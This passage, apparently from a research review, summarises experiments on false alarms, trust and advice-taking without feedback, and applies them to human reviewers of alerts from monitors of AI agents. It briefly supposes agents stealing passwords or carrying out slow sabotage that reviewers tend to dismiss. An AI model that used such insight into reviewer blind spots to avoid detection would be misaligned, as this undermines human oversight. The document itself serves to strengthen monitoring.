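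In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of alarms, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. Researchers call this loss of response after many false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

Many students did not match their response rate to the alarms' reliability, although the group averages for the less reliable alarms looked much like probability matching. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them and 3 responded to nearly all. The other 16 responded to only some alarms, and most of these students responded more often than matching would predict. They responded to 20% of alarms when the positive predictive value was 10%, and to 66% when it was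 50%.

That is far less matching than Bliss and colleagues found, possibly because the students in the plant had the true figures and a simple points system, which made the best policy easier to see. The count also depends on how a mixed strategy is defined. Schuler points out that someone who responds to everything and then switches to ignoring everything would count as having one.

Ignoring an alarm that was usually false was the right decision here, at least for earning points. It also left more time for ordering supplies, and students with less reliable alarms completed more orders. Manzey and colleagues accept that the same choice could be disastrous in a real plant, where a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. They recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm in plants where operators can't check them.

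### Alarms that operators can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image of the container's heat distribution, which always showed whether an alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked nearly every alarm, and nobody ignored 90% or more.

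The third experiment added a second reading, so a full check took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often in every group, but only 3 of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, another 60 students also had to exchange coolant between tanks, which reduced checking much more. Those with the least reliable alarms now ignored most of them, and 3 of these 12 students ignored more than 90%.

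| Experiment | Students | Conditions | Main response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | No checking | Ignored about 84% |
| Second | 80 | Check of about 8 seconds | Checked nearly all |
| Third | 60 | Check of about 14 seconds | Checked most |
| Fourth | 60 | Checking possible, extra task | Ignored most |

In the second experiment, where students could check the alarms, those with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions. They were correct 98% of the time when only 10% of alarms were true (a positive predictive value of 10%), compared with 82% when 70% were true, because students with better alarms often responded without checking. Students seemed to fear misses more than false alarms. When 90% of alarms were true, many accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when 10% were true, hardly anyone accepted the same risk of passing a faulty one,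 although the penalties were equal. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses feel more serious, or that people find it easier to excuse an error made by following a machine than one made by ignoring it.

Some of this checking was probably wasteful. In the three groups with the less reliable alarms, students who could check completed about 14 fewer orders per block than those in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. At a positive predictive value of 10%, there were about 42 alarms per block, and checking led to roughly 3 more correct decisions than ignoring them all, worth about 13 points. At 30%, it led to about 12 more, worth 48 points. These figures are rough because they compare different students, but checking seems to have gained more points than it lost in every group except the one with the least reliable alarms.

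Schuler's own experiment shows what happens when checks are expensive. He had 125 students steer a marker on one screen while an automatic aid warned of threats that they could verify by switching to another. He didn't tell them how reliable the aid was, but they learned how they had done after every trial. A simple rule says when checking is worthwhile. It beats ignoring the alarm if

positive predictive value × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > cost of checking

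and it beats responding blindly if

(1 − positive predictive value) × (value of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm) > cost of checking

where a correct silence means rightly taking no action. A correct decision about a threat was worth up to 5 points, errors carried no further penalty, and a check cost about 4 points in lost steering. The positive predictive value would therefore have to be above 79% and below 21% at the same time, so checking never paid. Students still checked between 40% and 65% of alarms in the last quarter of the session, depending on their group. The 4-point cost comes from comparing trials with and without checks, so it may partly reflect differences between the people who checked a lot and those who didn't.

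In the group with the least reliable aid, where 18% of alarms were correct, the share of alarms that students ignored without checking rose from 8% in the first quarter to 36% in the last. The cry-wolf effect therefore appeared even though students could check the alarms. Schuler also pooled results from 22 earlier studies and found that people switched from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them when about 70% of alarms were correct. The exact figure is uncertain because his estimates for checking come from only three publications.

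A reviewer of agent sessions has a harder task than any of these students. A check in the laboratory took seconds and always gave the right answer, whereas reading a transcript can take many minutes and produces a judgment that may be wrong. Reviewers with a long queue and a monitor whose positive predictive value is near 1.6% are probably most like the busy group, which ignored most of its alarms. However, that group consisted of students in a simulated plant, and reviewers whose job is to read alerts may well be more conscientious.

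### Trust or calculation

According to Lee and See, trust links people's beliefs about a machine to their behaviour. *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) tested this. Its 56 students match those in the first plant experiment in number, sex and average age, so the paper is almost certainly another analysis of the same people and not independent evidence.

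After the practice block, the students estimated how many correct and incorrect alarms they had seen. Their estimates were good but skewed towards the middle. They overestimated the reliability of the alarm that was correct 10% of the time, underestimated those that were correct 70% and 90% of the time, and were about right on the other two. The students had received complete feedback on 100 cases, so operators who receive none are unlikely to do better.

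The students also marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. How often they responded correlated more strongly with the reliability they perceived (0.65) than with their trust (0.35). In a statistical test, trust did not explain the link between perceived reliability and behaviour. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that when people can't check an alarm, they may simply work out which response gives the best result.

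Trust ratings were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time and higher for those that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the students were rating how predictable the alarm was. If so, this single scale may not have measured the kind of trust that Lee and See meant. They also cite a 2009 study by Bustamante that likewise found little sign that trust was the link, and two earlier studies, by Lees and Lee and by Madhavan and colleagues, that found trust and behaviour closely related.

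According to the later account by Manzey and colleagues, the students saw the alarm's true figures before the test began. Someone who knows that 90% of alarms are false hardly needs trust to decide what to do. Trust could matter more for an operator who has no figures and never learns outcomes, because that operator faces much more uncertainty, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

Schuler's students had to learn the aid's reliability as they went along, and their behaviour also changed more than their stated trust. Average trust was higher for more reliable aids but didn't change significantly during the session, while students steadily checked less and followed or ignored the aid more. Schuler notes that averages can hide opposite changes in individuals. Still, a manager who asked reviewers how much they trusted a monitor would learn only a limited amount about how they treated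 its alerts.

### Whether false alarms damage reliance on silence

Meyer's view is that false alarms should affect only compliance with alarms, and misses should affect only reliance on silence. This is difficult to test because lowering the alarm threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, therefore expect operators to comply less with alarms and rely more on silence as designers lower the threshold.

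Wiczorek and colleagues varied the two kinds of error separately in the blurred-digit experiment mentioned earlier, which gave its 60 students outcome feedback. Two groups had cues with a negative predictive value of 90% and positive predictive values of 75% and 95%. The other two groups had cues with a positive predictive value of 90% and negative predictive values of 75% and 95%.

The accuracy of red cues affected how students used green ones, but making green cues less accurate did not change how far students followed red ones. Students whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green cues, while those whose red cues were right 75% of the time showed no sign of doing so, even though their green cues were right 90% of the time. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), the same researchers report this asymmetry in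 response times as well. The asymmetry did not appear in the students' subjective estimates.

In this experiment, every image came with a red or green cue, and the feedback exposed false alarms and misses equally. The common explanation that people notice false alarms more easily than misses therefore doesn't fit well, though the students may still have paid more attention to the red cues. Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that people fear misses so much that any sign of poor quality makes them unwilling to rely on the absence of an alarm.

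Earlier experiments conflict on whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. As Schuler recounts, Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that the effects were largely separate. A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared an aid that made only false alarms with one that made only misses, each 60% reliable. Misses reduced only people's reliance on the aid's silence, but false alarms reduced both that reliance and compliance with its alarms. People with the false-alarm aid also did worse at a second task, tracking a target, than people with no aid.

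Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people rely less on the system when it raised no alarm. In their first experiment, every student in the three groups with the least reliable alarms let nearly all green-lit containers pass. But green lights in those groups were right 86% to 98% of the time, and they were most accurate where alarms were least reliable. That accuracy could have hidden any harm from false alarms, and the researchers say they did not design the experiments to detect such effects. The blurred-digit experiment is the better test because it held the accuracy of silence constant.

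When students could check green lights, a small drop in the lights' accuracy made them check much more often. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students checked almost no green lights when 98% were correct but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. In the fourth experiment, the extra task kept students busier and reduced the figure at 93% to about 9%.

These findings are hard to apply to reviewers because the students could find out when the alarm had missed something. Still, Wiczorek and colleagues' result suggests that operators may use the false alarms they see to judge whether a monitor's silence can be trusted. A reviewer who sees almost only false alarms could lose confidence in the whole monitor, even if it misses very little.

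### Where operators look

Responses to alarms show little about what operators do between them, so Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) used an eye-tracker in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*. Their 65 engineering students did three tasks in a simulated aircraft, including watching four engine gauges for faults. Four groups had an alarm that gave no false alarms but signalled only 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, depending on the group. A fifth group had no alarm.

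Students with the two best alarms looked at the gauges less and spent the time on steering. Those with the worst alarm, which caught 69% of faults, looked at the gauges about as much as the group without an alarm. Their steering started out good but got worse over the three blocks, while everyone else's improved. By the last block, all four alarm groups were detecting about the same number of faults, counting those caught by either the student or the alarm, so the extra attention to the gauges had not given students with the worst alarm an advantage in detection.

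This pattern fits Wickens and Dixon's review of 20 studies, which Schuler describes. The review found that an aid with less than about 70% reliability is worse than no aid. The students in Onnasch and colleagues' worst group detected faults at least as well as the no-alarm group, but they had to work harder to do so.

The experiment also partly resembles monitoring without feedback, because faulty gauges reset themselves after 10 seconds and a student who was looking elsewhere might never learn that the alarm had missed a fault. Students found 51% to 75% of the faults that the alarm missed. The group with the best alarm found the smallest share, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. After the second block, the students rated the alarm's reliability from 0 to 100%.

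If students had rated the alarms by counting the faults they knew about, they would have overrated every alarm. The best one, for example, would have looked 97% reliable, because students would have known about the 15 faults it signalled but noticed the one it missed only about half the time. The table compares their ratings with such a count, using the average detection rates over all three blocks.

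| Faults the alarm signalled | What a count of known faults would suggest | Students' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 75% | 67% |
| 75% | 81% | 72% |
| 88% | 92% | 80% |
| 94% | 97% | 87% |

Every group rated its alarm well below what the count would suggest. The ratings were close to the truth for the two worst alarms and about 7 points too low for the two best. Unseen misses did not make the students overconfident, perhaps because the few misses they noticed weighed heavily in their memory, or because they guessed that there had been others. The result may not extend to agent monitoring, because these students could catch misses by glancing at a gauge, while a reviewer who reads only flagged sessions can go months without seeing a miss.

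### Alarms graded by likelihood

Ordinary alarms have two states, so an operator sees the same red light whether the monitor's evidence of a problem is strong or weak. A likelihood alarm has three or more states, such as "danger", "warning" and "safe". The extra states let operators focus on the alerts most likely to be real, even without feedback on individual cases.

Graded alarms can give operators more information than two-state alarms. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had graduate students look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in images of luggage, 30% of which contained one. An automatic aid was correct on 70%, 80% or 90% of images. At 70%, its two-state version flagged 42 images in 100, and 21 of those contained a forbidden item. The graded version marked 13 of the same 42 images "Danger" and 29 "Warning", and forbidden items were present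 in 9 and 12 of them respectively. Someone who couldn't see the images and assumed that only those marked "Danger" contained a forbidden item would be right about 26 of the 42. With the two-state version, they couldn't expect to be right about more than 21.

With the 90% aid, there is less to gain from grading the alarms. Its two-state version flagged 34 images, 27 of them correctly. With the graded version, someone who responded only to "Danger" would be right about 28 images.

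Earlier experiments give likelihood alarms qualified support. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, in which six students each completed about 8,000 trials and a four-state alarm helped only when their other task was difficult. Manzey and colleagues recommend likelihood alarms where operators can't check, because two members of the group had found in another experiment that the alarms significantly improve decisions in that situation. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk conclude from recent research that three-state alarms can reduce the performance problems caused by two-state alarms.

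Zhou's students could check the aid's judgments, because they saw every image and had nine seconds to decide. Zhou told them how reliable the aid was and does not mention giving feedback on individual images. Each student used both versions, along with a third that hid the images it judged safe. Zhou measured performance by sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes images with forbidden items from images without them, regardless of any bias towards one answer. If someone is equally accurate on both kinds of image, their sensitivity can be converted into a percentage of correct decisions.

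With the two-state alarm, students did better as the aid became more reliable, reaching the equivalent of about 92% correct with the 90% aid. With the likelihood alarm and the same aid, they reached only about 83%, which was worse than the aid alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two versions did not differ significantly. Zhou suggests that when an aid is nearly always right, the likelihood alarm's extra messages add little information but confuse people and give them more chances to overrule the aid.

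The finding is interesting but fragile. It rests on 18 valid datasets, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused students could account for much of the drop. Zhou recruited 21 students and explains only one exclusion, a man whose accuracy was below the aid's. Excluding people for that reason would tend to hide the same result that the 90% group produced. The target items also appeared in almost a third of the images, far more often than real screeners find them.

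## Experiments that withhold feedback on an adviser's accuracy

Several experiments with advisers have tested the effect of feedback directly, by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. A participant answers a question, gets the adviser's opinion and then answers again. The adviser may be a recorded voice, a statistical model or a chatbot. Participants who get no outcome feedback are in roughly the same position as a reviewer, except that an adviser gives an opinion on every question and a monitor is silent in nearly every case.

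People in these experiments judged an adviser they couldn't check largely by how often it agreed with them, even when it shared their mistakes.

### Advisers who make their own mistakes

Pescetelli and Yeung, whose agreement rule was described earlier, began with 46 volunteers. Two boxes of dots flashed on a screen for 160 milliseconds, and the volunteer said which had more dots and how sure they were. The volunteer then saw a photograph of a woman, heard a recorded voice give her opinion, and answered again. The program adjusted the difficulty so that first answers were right about 70% of the time. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such signal.

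Each volunteer did 500 trials with four advisers and met each adviser 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. All four said they were sure half the time, so volunteers couldn't identify the better advisers just by how often they said they were sure.

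These differences are hard to detect without feedback. By the agreement rule, a volunteer who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser in 62 of 100 trials and with a 60% accurate one in 54. Well-founded confidence is slightly easier to detect. If an 80% accurate adviser is sure in half the trials and always right in those, she must be right in 60% of the rest. The volunteer will then agree with her in 70% of the trials where she is sure and 54% of those where she isn't. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, both figures will be 62%.

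More accurate advisers nevertheless moved the volunteers' answers further, both with feedback (*p* = 0.008) and without it (*p* = 0.01). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Advisers whose confidence was well founded also had more influence in both groups.

Every 100 trials, the volunteers also rated how accurate and trustworthy each adviser was. Without feedback, these ratings differed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for well-founded confidence. With feedback, the *p*-values were 0.008 and 0.007.

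Pescetelli and Yeung found no significant difference between the groups in how well they told the advisers apart. But each group had only 23 people, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from feedback. Adviser accuracy also explained only about 2% of the variation in influence in either group. Even the volunteers who heard no tone learned after each block of 50 trials what percentage of their own final answers had been correct, a figure that reviewers often lack.

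### Advisers who share the person's mistakes

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. The program had the correct answers, so it could make an adviser agree with mistakes more or less often. The table shows how the four advisers behaved in a typical set of ten trials, in which seven of the volunteer's first answers were right and three were wrong. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, give the chance that a first answer was right when the adviser agreed and when the adviser disagreed.

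| Adviser | Agrees when volunteer is right | Agrees when volunteer is wrong | Volunteer right, given agreement | Volunteer right, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 81% | 25% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 92% | 38% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 69% | 75% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 60% | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 75% | 63% |

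The adviser in the second row is very useful, because the volunteer is almost certainly right when she agrees and should usually switch when she disagrees. The adviser in the third row would mislead a volunteer who took her advice at face value, because the volunteer is slightly more likely to be right when she disagrees than when she agrees.

Volunteers who got no feedback trusted the two advisers who often agreed with them more than the two who didn't. Their ratings showed no sign that they could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Volunteers who got feedback could tell them apart. They also trusted advisers somewhat more for agreeing with them, though they had no good reason to once they could see who was right.

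Without feedback, people's behaviour reflected the advisers' accuracy slightly more than their ratings did. Agreement had the larger effect on how far people moved their answers, but accuracy also had a small effect, at the edge of significance (*p* = 0.05). Pescetelli and Yeung think the volunteers' own confidence explains the effect of accuracy. People tend to be surer when they are right, and the accurate advisers agreed more often with correct answers, so someone who gave more weight to agreement on confident answers would slightly favour the accurate advisers.

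The third experiment tested that idea on 48 volunteers by giving all three advisers the same accuracy (70%) and the same overall agreement rate (58%). The advisers differed only in which correct answers they agreed with. The first agreed with 80% of a volunteer's confident correct answers and 60% of the hesitant ones. The second did the reverse, and the third agreed with 70% of both.

Without feedback, people rated the adviser who backed their confident answers most trustworthy, and she influenced them most. She was significantly ahead of the even-handed adviser but not of the one who backed hesitant answers. With feedback, the order roughly reversed, and people most trusted the adviser who backed their hesitant answers. This makes sense because she reassured them when they were right but likely to waver. The theory had predicted that without feedback people would trust this adviser least,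 but they rated the even-handed one slightly lower.

### Agreement with a statistical model

The same habit appears when the adviser is a machine. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked people recruited online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. They earned a dollar if their final answer to one randomly chosen question was correct.

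In the first experiment, 301 people answered 20 questions on which, according to a pilot study, most people feel sure of their answer and at least 80% give the same one. The majority answer was right on 14 of the 20. Lu and Yin built three models that were also right on 14 questions each, but that matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20. To lower a model's agreement without changing its accuracy, they added one new mistake for each majority mistake they corrected. The 100% model therefore repeated all six of the majority's mistakes, while the 40% model avoided those six and made six others.

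Without having received any feedback, everyone then answered 10 harder questions on which all three models made the same predictions. When their first prediction differed from the model's, people who had seen high agreement in the first part switched to the model's answer significantly more often than those who had seen low agreement (*p* = 0.004). The difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation.

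Agreement also made people rely more on the model's wrong predictions. They liked the model more in general but had not learned when to trust it. They rated the high-agreement model as more accurate, competent and reliable, and said they understood it better. The low-agreement model would have made the better partner on the first 20 questions because it was right wherever most people were wrong, while the high-agreement model's predictions almost always matched what people already believed.

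A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people typically felt about the questions on which the model agreed or disagreed with them. Lu and Yin expected people to rely on the model more after it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about, and less after it disagreed on such questions, as the theory of confidence-weighted agreement implies. Neither prediction held in every condition. Disagreement on questions people felt sure about reduced reliance when most of the agreement had also come on such questions, but it had no detectable effect when most of the agreement had come on questions they were unsure about.

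The participants' estimates of their own accuracy suggest a reason. People who faced many uncertain questions rated the model's accuracy lower, but they also rated their own lower, and their reliance on the model roughly followed the difference between the two ratings. A new reviewer who feels out of their depth might likewise keep relying on a monitor that contradicts the few judgments they are sure of. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's, though. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most eight of 12 questions. Dropping people because of what happened during an experiment can make randomly assigned groups differ in other ways.

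### When people learn the model's overall accuracy

Lu and Yin's second experiment repeated the first, except that after the 20 easy questions, all 466 participants learned what share the model had got right, which was either 50% or 80%. They still didn't learn the answers to individual questions. This summary feedback largely replaced agreement as the basis for relying on the model. Participants relied on it more when they knew it had got 80% right, while the amount of earlier agreement had no significant overall effect.

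The pattern may have reversed among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate. Those who had often disagreed with it seemed to rely on it slightly more than those who had often agreed, but the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people begin to doubt themselves when they learn that a model they often disagreed with was usually right.

The agreement rule leads to the same inference. Someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model on half the questions should conclude that their own answers are guesses, and someone who agrees with it on 80% of them should conclude that they are always right. Both conclusions would have been wrong here, because people who gave the majority answers were right 70% of the time whichever model they saw. But the conclusions are reasonable for anyone who assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of their own.

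The result is encouraging for developers who can't tell reviewers the outcome of each case, because a single figure for overall accuracy was enough to stop people from favouring a model for agreeing with them. However, this figure was easy to use because the model was right at least half the time and overall accuracy described its performance fairly well. Overall accuracy would not be a good description of a monitor for rare misbehaviour.

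### Agreement that raises confidence instead of reliance

People don't always rely more on a model that agrees with them. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. ("Homophily" is the tendency to favour others who resemble oneself.) In the first part, 10 of the 15 cases were hard ones on which two real models made opposite predictions. The program chose which model's prediction to show so that the advice matched the participant's own prediction in one, five or nine of those 10 cases. Some participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested.

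In the second part, where nobody got feedback, the amount of earlier agreement had little effect on how often people followed the model. The clearest sign of an effect was that the group with five agreements followed the model more often than the group with one, but only among people who had received no feedback earlier. The group with nine agreements did not follow it more often than the group with five. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have dismissed the model that agreed with them most as redundant and the one that agreed least as error-prone.

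Agreement did affect people's confidence in their own ability. Among those who got no feedback, people whose adviser agreed with them five times rated their confidence in their predictions 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than people whose adviser agreed with them once. Feedback removed this effect. People's confidence had little to do with skill, because first predictions on the hard cases were right only 45% of the time.

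The results may differ from Lu and Yin's because of the choice of cases. Lu and Yin's participants agreed or disagreed with the model on questions they felt sure about, whereas in Fogliato and colleagues' study the agreement came mostly on hard cases, where it should be weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Fogliato and colleagues also told everyone in advance that the model was well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often rearrests happened, so participants may have had less need to judge it by whether it agreed with them.

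Feedback also made people rely less on the model overall. In the group with the least agreement, 76% of final predictions matched the model's without feedback, compared with 66% with it. This may well have been an improvement, because on hard cases one of the two models was always wrong, so people who received feedback saw many mistakes that the others could not notice.

If this carries over to monitoring, it may affect how reviewers see their own ability. A reviewer who closes an alert and then finds that a second monitor didn't flag the session may feel more skilled, even if both missed the same problem.

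### Chatbots that are always right or always wrong

In the experiments described so far, good and bad advisers differed only modestly, and a larger difference should be easier to notice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the largest difference possible. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group.

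The test was the fifth conversation, in which the chatbot always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt very unsure about. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second got no feedback. The table shows how often the chatbot changed the student's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
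|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied less on the chatbot that had always been wrong, though most still switched to its answers. Without feedback, its record made no difference. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were unsure of their own answers, but that can't explain switching rates near 90%.

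These two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. The third experiment therefore randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a chatbot that was always right or always wrong in the first four rounds. Students were also much harder to persuade, because the last question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

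About half of the students had conversations. The others saw only a one-line hint that gave the AI assistant's answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

| | Conversation, always right before | Conversation, always wrong before | Hint, always right before | Hint, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
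| Without feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

The chatbot's record again clearly affected students only when they received feedback. Without feedback, students in conversations gave way slightly more often to the chatbot that had always been wrong, although the gap could easily be due to chance. A good record made the chatbot far more persuasive when students had feedback, which was harmful because the chatbot had switched to arguing for a false answer. Feedback on a monitor's past performance could likewise lead operators to trust it too much if it later gets worse.

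The students who got no feedback could still detect some mistakes. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. This gap was already there in the first conversation, so it seems to reflect false claims being harder to defend rather than students learning about the chatbot. When asked afterwards to rate from 1 to 7 how often the chatbot had been wrong, the students gave the always-right version an average of 3.0 and the always-wrong version an average of 4.0.

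So students could reject a false claim, and even suspect that the chatbot made mistakes, but still follow it on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. A reviewer might similarly close one dubious alert after another without thinking less of the monitor. The cry-wolf effect is the opposite pattern, in which false alarms make people less responsive to later alarms, but the people who showed it in the chemical plant experiments had already seen the alarm's true figures.

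Trust in the chatbot was also high from the beginning. In a fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, a newer model, GPT-5, persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four correct answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, but the increase was not significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with a lot of trust in such systems and lose it when they see errors. This fits the remark by Lucas and colleagues that people assume machines are perfect until they learn otherwise. If this holds for monitors, an operator who never learns outcomes may keep their initial opinion of the monitor.

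### Why one group learned and another did not

Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers could tell an 80% accurate adviser from a 60% accurate one without feedback, but Jones and colleagues' students failed to distinguish a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong. Differences in the experiments' designs explain most of this apparent contradiction.

In the chatbot experiments, how often the chatbot agreed with a student gave no information about its accuracy. The first four conversations covered two questions that the student had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. A chatbot that was always right agreed with the student's correct answers and disagreed with the incorrect ones, while one that was always wrong did the opposite. Both versions therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice. A student who judged the chatbot by agreement,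 even weighted by confidence, would have given both versions the same rating.

Set side by side, the designs show what people respond to when they get no feedback.

| Experiment | Difference between advisers | Held equal | Result without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pescetelli and Yeung, first | Accuracy, and with it agreement | Share of confident advice | Influence followed accuracy |
| Pescetelli and Yeung, second | Accuracy and agreement, separately | – | Trust followed agreement only |
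| Lu and Yin, first | Agreement | Accuracy | Reliance followed agreement |
| Jones and colleagues, second and third | Accuracy | Agreement | Reliance did not follow accuracy |

The questions would probably have been too hard for people to learn how reliable the chatbot was, even if its agreement had not been balanced. Students got 49% of the original 30 questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing, whereas people in the dot task were right 70% of the time. People who are guessing can't judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence across the four experiments were wrong.

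The students also had only four conversations before the final test, while the volunteers in the dot experiment met each adviser 100 times. Four cases would be very few for detecting the difference between 62% and 54% agreement, though they might be enough for someone who knows the subject to spot an adviser who is always wrong.

Unlike the recorded voices, the chatbot could also argue. A fluent explanation might make a wrong answer seem plausible and hide a clue the student would otherwise have noticed. In the third experiment, conversations changed 42% of final answers and hints changed 17%, so arguing certainly made the chatbot more persuasive. But it can't be the main reason students failed to learn, because those who saw only hints, without feedback, didn't learn either.

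People can also judge an adviser's quality from its answers without relying on agreement. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people discount others' opinions in favour of their own and how advisers acquire reputations. Jones and colleagues describe a task in which participants guessed the years of historical events and were given an adviser's best guess and a range. Participants could adjust to the quality of the advice without being told the answers.

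Participants might have judged an adviser's accuracy without feedback in three ways. They could notice a very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020 for the signing of the US constitution, which shows that the adviser knows very little. They could notice an answer that must be badly wrong, such as 1450. Or an answer such as 1778 could be close enough to remind them of what they half know, which would make the adviser look competent. A two-choice answer reveals much less about the adviser's accuracy, because a wrong choice between two plausible options doesn't look absurd.

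Monitors differ in how much of this kind of evidence they provide. A flag with no explanation resembles a two-choice answer. An alert that identifies a particular action and includes a reason for suspicion gives the reviewer a claim to test against their own knowledge. If the explanation is that an agent stole a password, but the transcript contains no password, the reviewer has found an error without outcome feedback. This only helps with alerts, because a missed problem comes with no explanation to check.

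### From advisers to monitors

None of these experiments involved a monitor or people who review AI systems. The participants were students, volunteers and people recruited online, who spent at most a few hours with their advisers and had little at stake. People without feedback took agreement as a sign of quality with both human voices and a statistical model, so this finding is the most likely to carry over. The strength of the habit among trained reviewers is much less certain.

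The one-line hint is probably the closest match to an ordinary alert, because it states a conclusion and can't respond to objections. Without feedback, hints had limited influence on students who felt sure of their answers, regardless of how accurate the hints had been. But many monitors of AI agents are language models, and one that writes a paragraph defending each alert falls between a hint and a conversation, a case Jones and colleagues did not test. The monitored agent's transcript may also sway the reviewer, who reads it before deciding whether to believe the alert, since it often contains fluent reasons for what the agent did.

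When problems are rare, a competent reviewer can disagree with most alerts from even a fairly good monitor. In the worked example, the reviewer would reject about 500 of the 508 alerts, whereas people in the experiments agreed with most advisers more than half the time. If reviewers respond as Lu and Yin's participants did, they will come to distrust the monitor, and the alerts that match what they already consider suspicious will do the most to restore their trust.

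That could mislead a developer who asks reviewers which of two monitors is better. Suppose one catches crude password theft, which reviewers recognise at once, and the other catches slow sabotage, which they tend to dismiss as ordinary work. The reviewers will probably prefer the first. The second resembles the accurate adviser who often disagreed, and it may be more useful to the developer because it catches what the reviewers miss.

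The participants also gave their own answer before seeing the adviser's, an advantage that reviewers usually lack. A reviewer normally opens a session because the monitor has flagged it. Knowing this may affect how they read the transcript, in which case their agreement with the monitor is not an independent judgment. Developers could restore some independence by mixing flagged and unflagged sessions and hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. Fogliato and colleagues asked for predictions first partly because earlier research had found that this made people less likely to over-rely on a model.

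These experiments provide almost no evidence about how people rely on an adviser's silence. Every adviser answered every question, so participants always had an answer to agree or disagree with. When a monitor flags nothing and nobody opens the session, the operator has no chance to disagree with the monitor.

Reviewers also work in teams and can ask each other for a second opinion. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a similar situation on a computer. Their simulated agents repeatedly chose between two answers and learned which other agents to trust. Half started with a bias towards one answer and half towards the other. Without feedback, they came to trust those who shared their bias. When they also chose their advisers according to trust, the two biases could persist even if the agents learned the correct answer after 80% of decisions. When they learned it after fewer than 40%, the biases sometimes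 became more extreme.

When the simulated agents consulted each other at random and gave every opinion its full weight, their biases tended to fade even without feedback. A team could make consultation random by assigning second readers at random instead of letting reviewers choose colleagues they usually agree with. Getting reviewers to give those opinions full weight would be harder, since they can still discount an opinion they didn't ask for.

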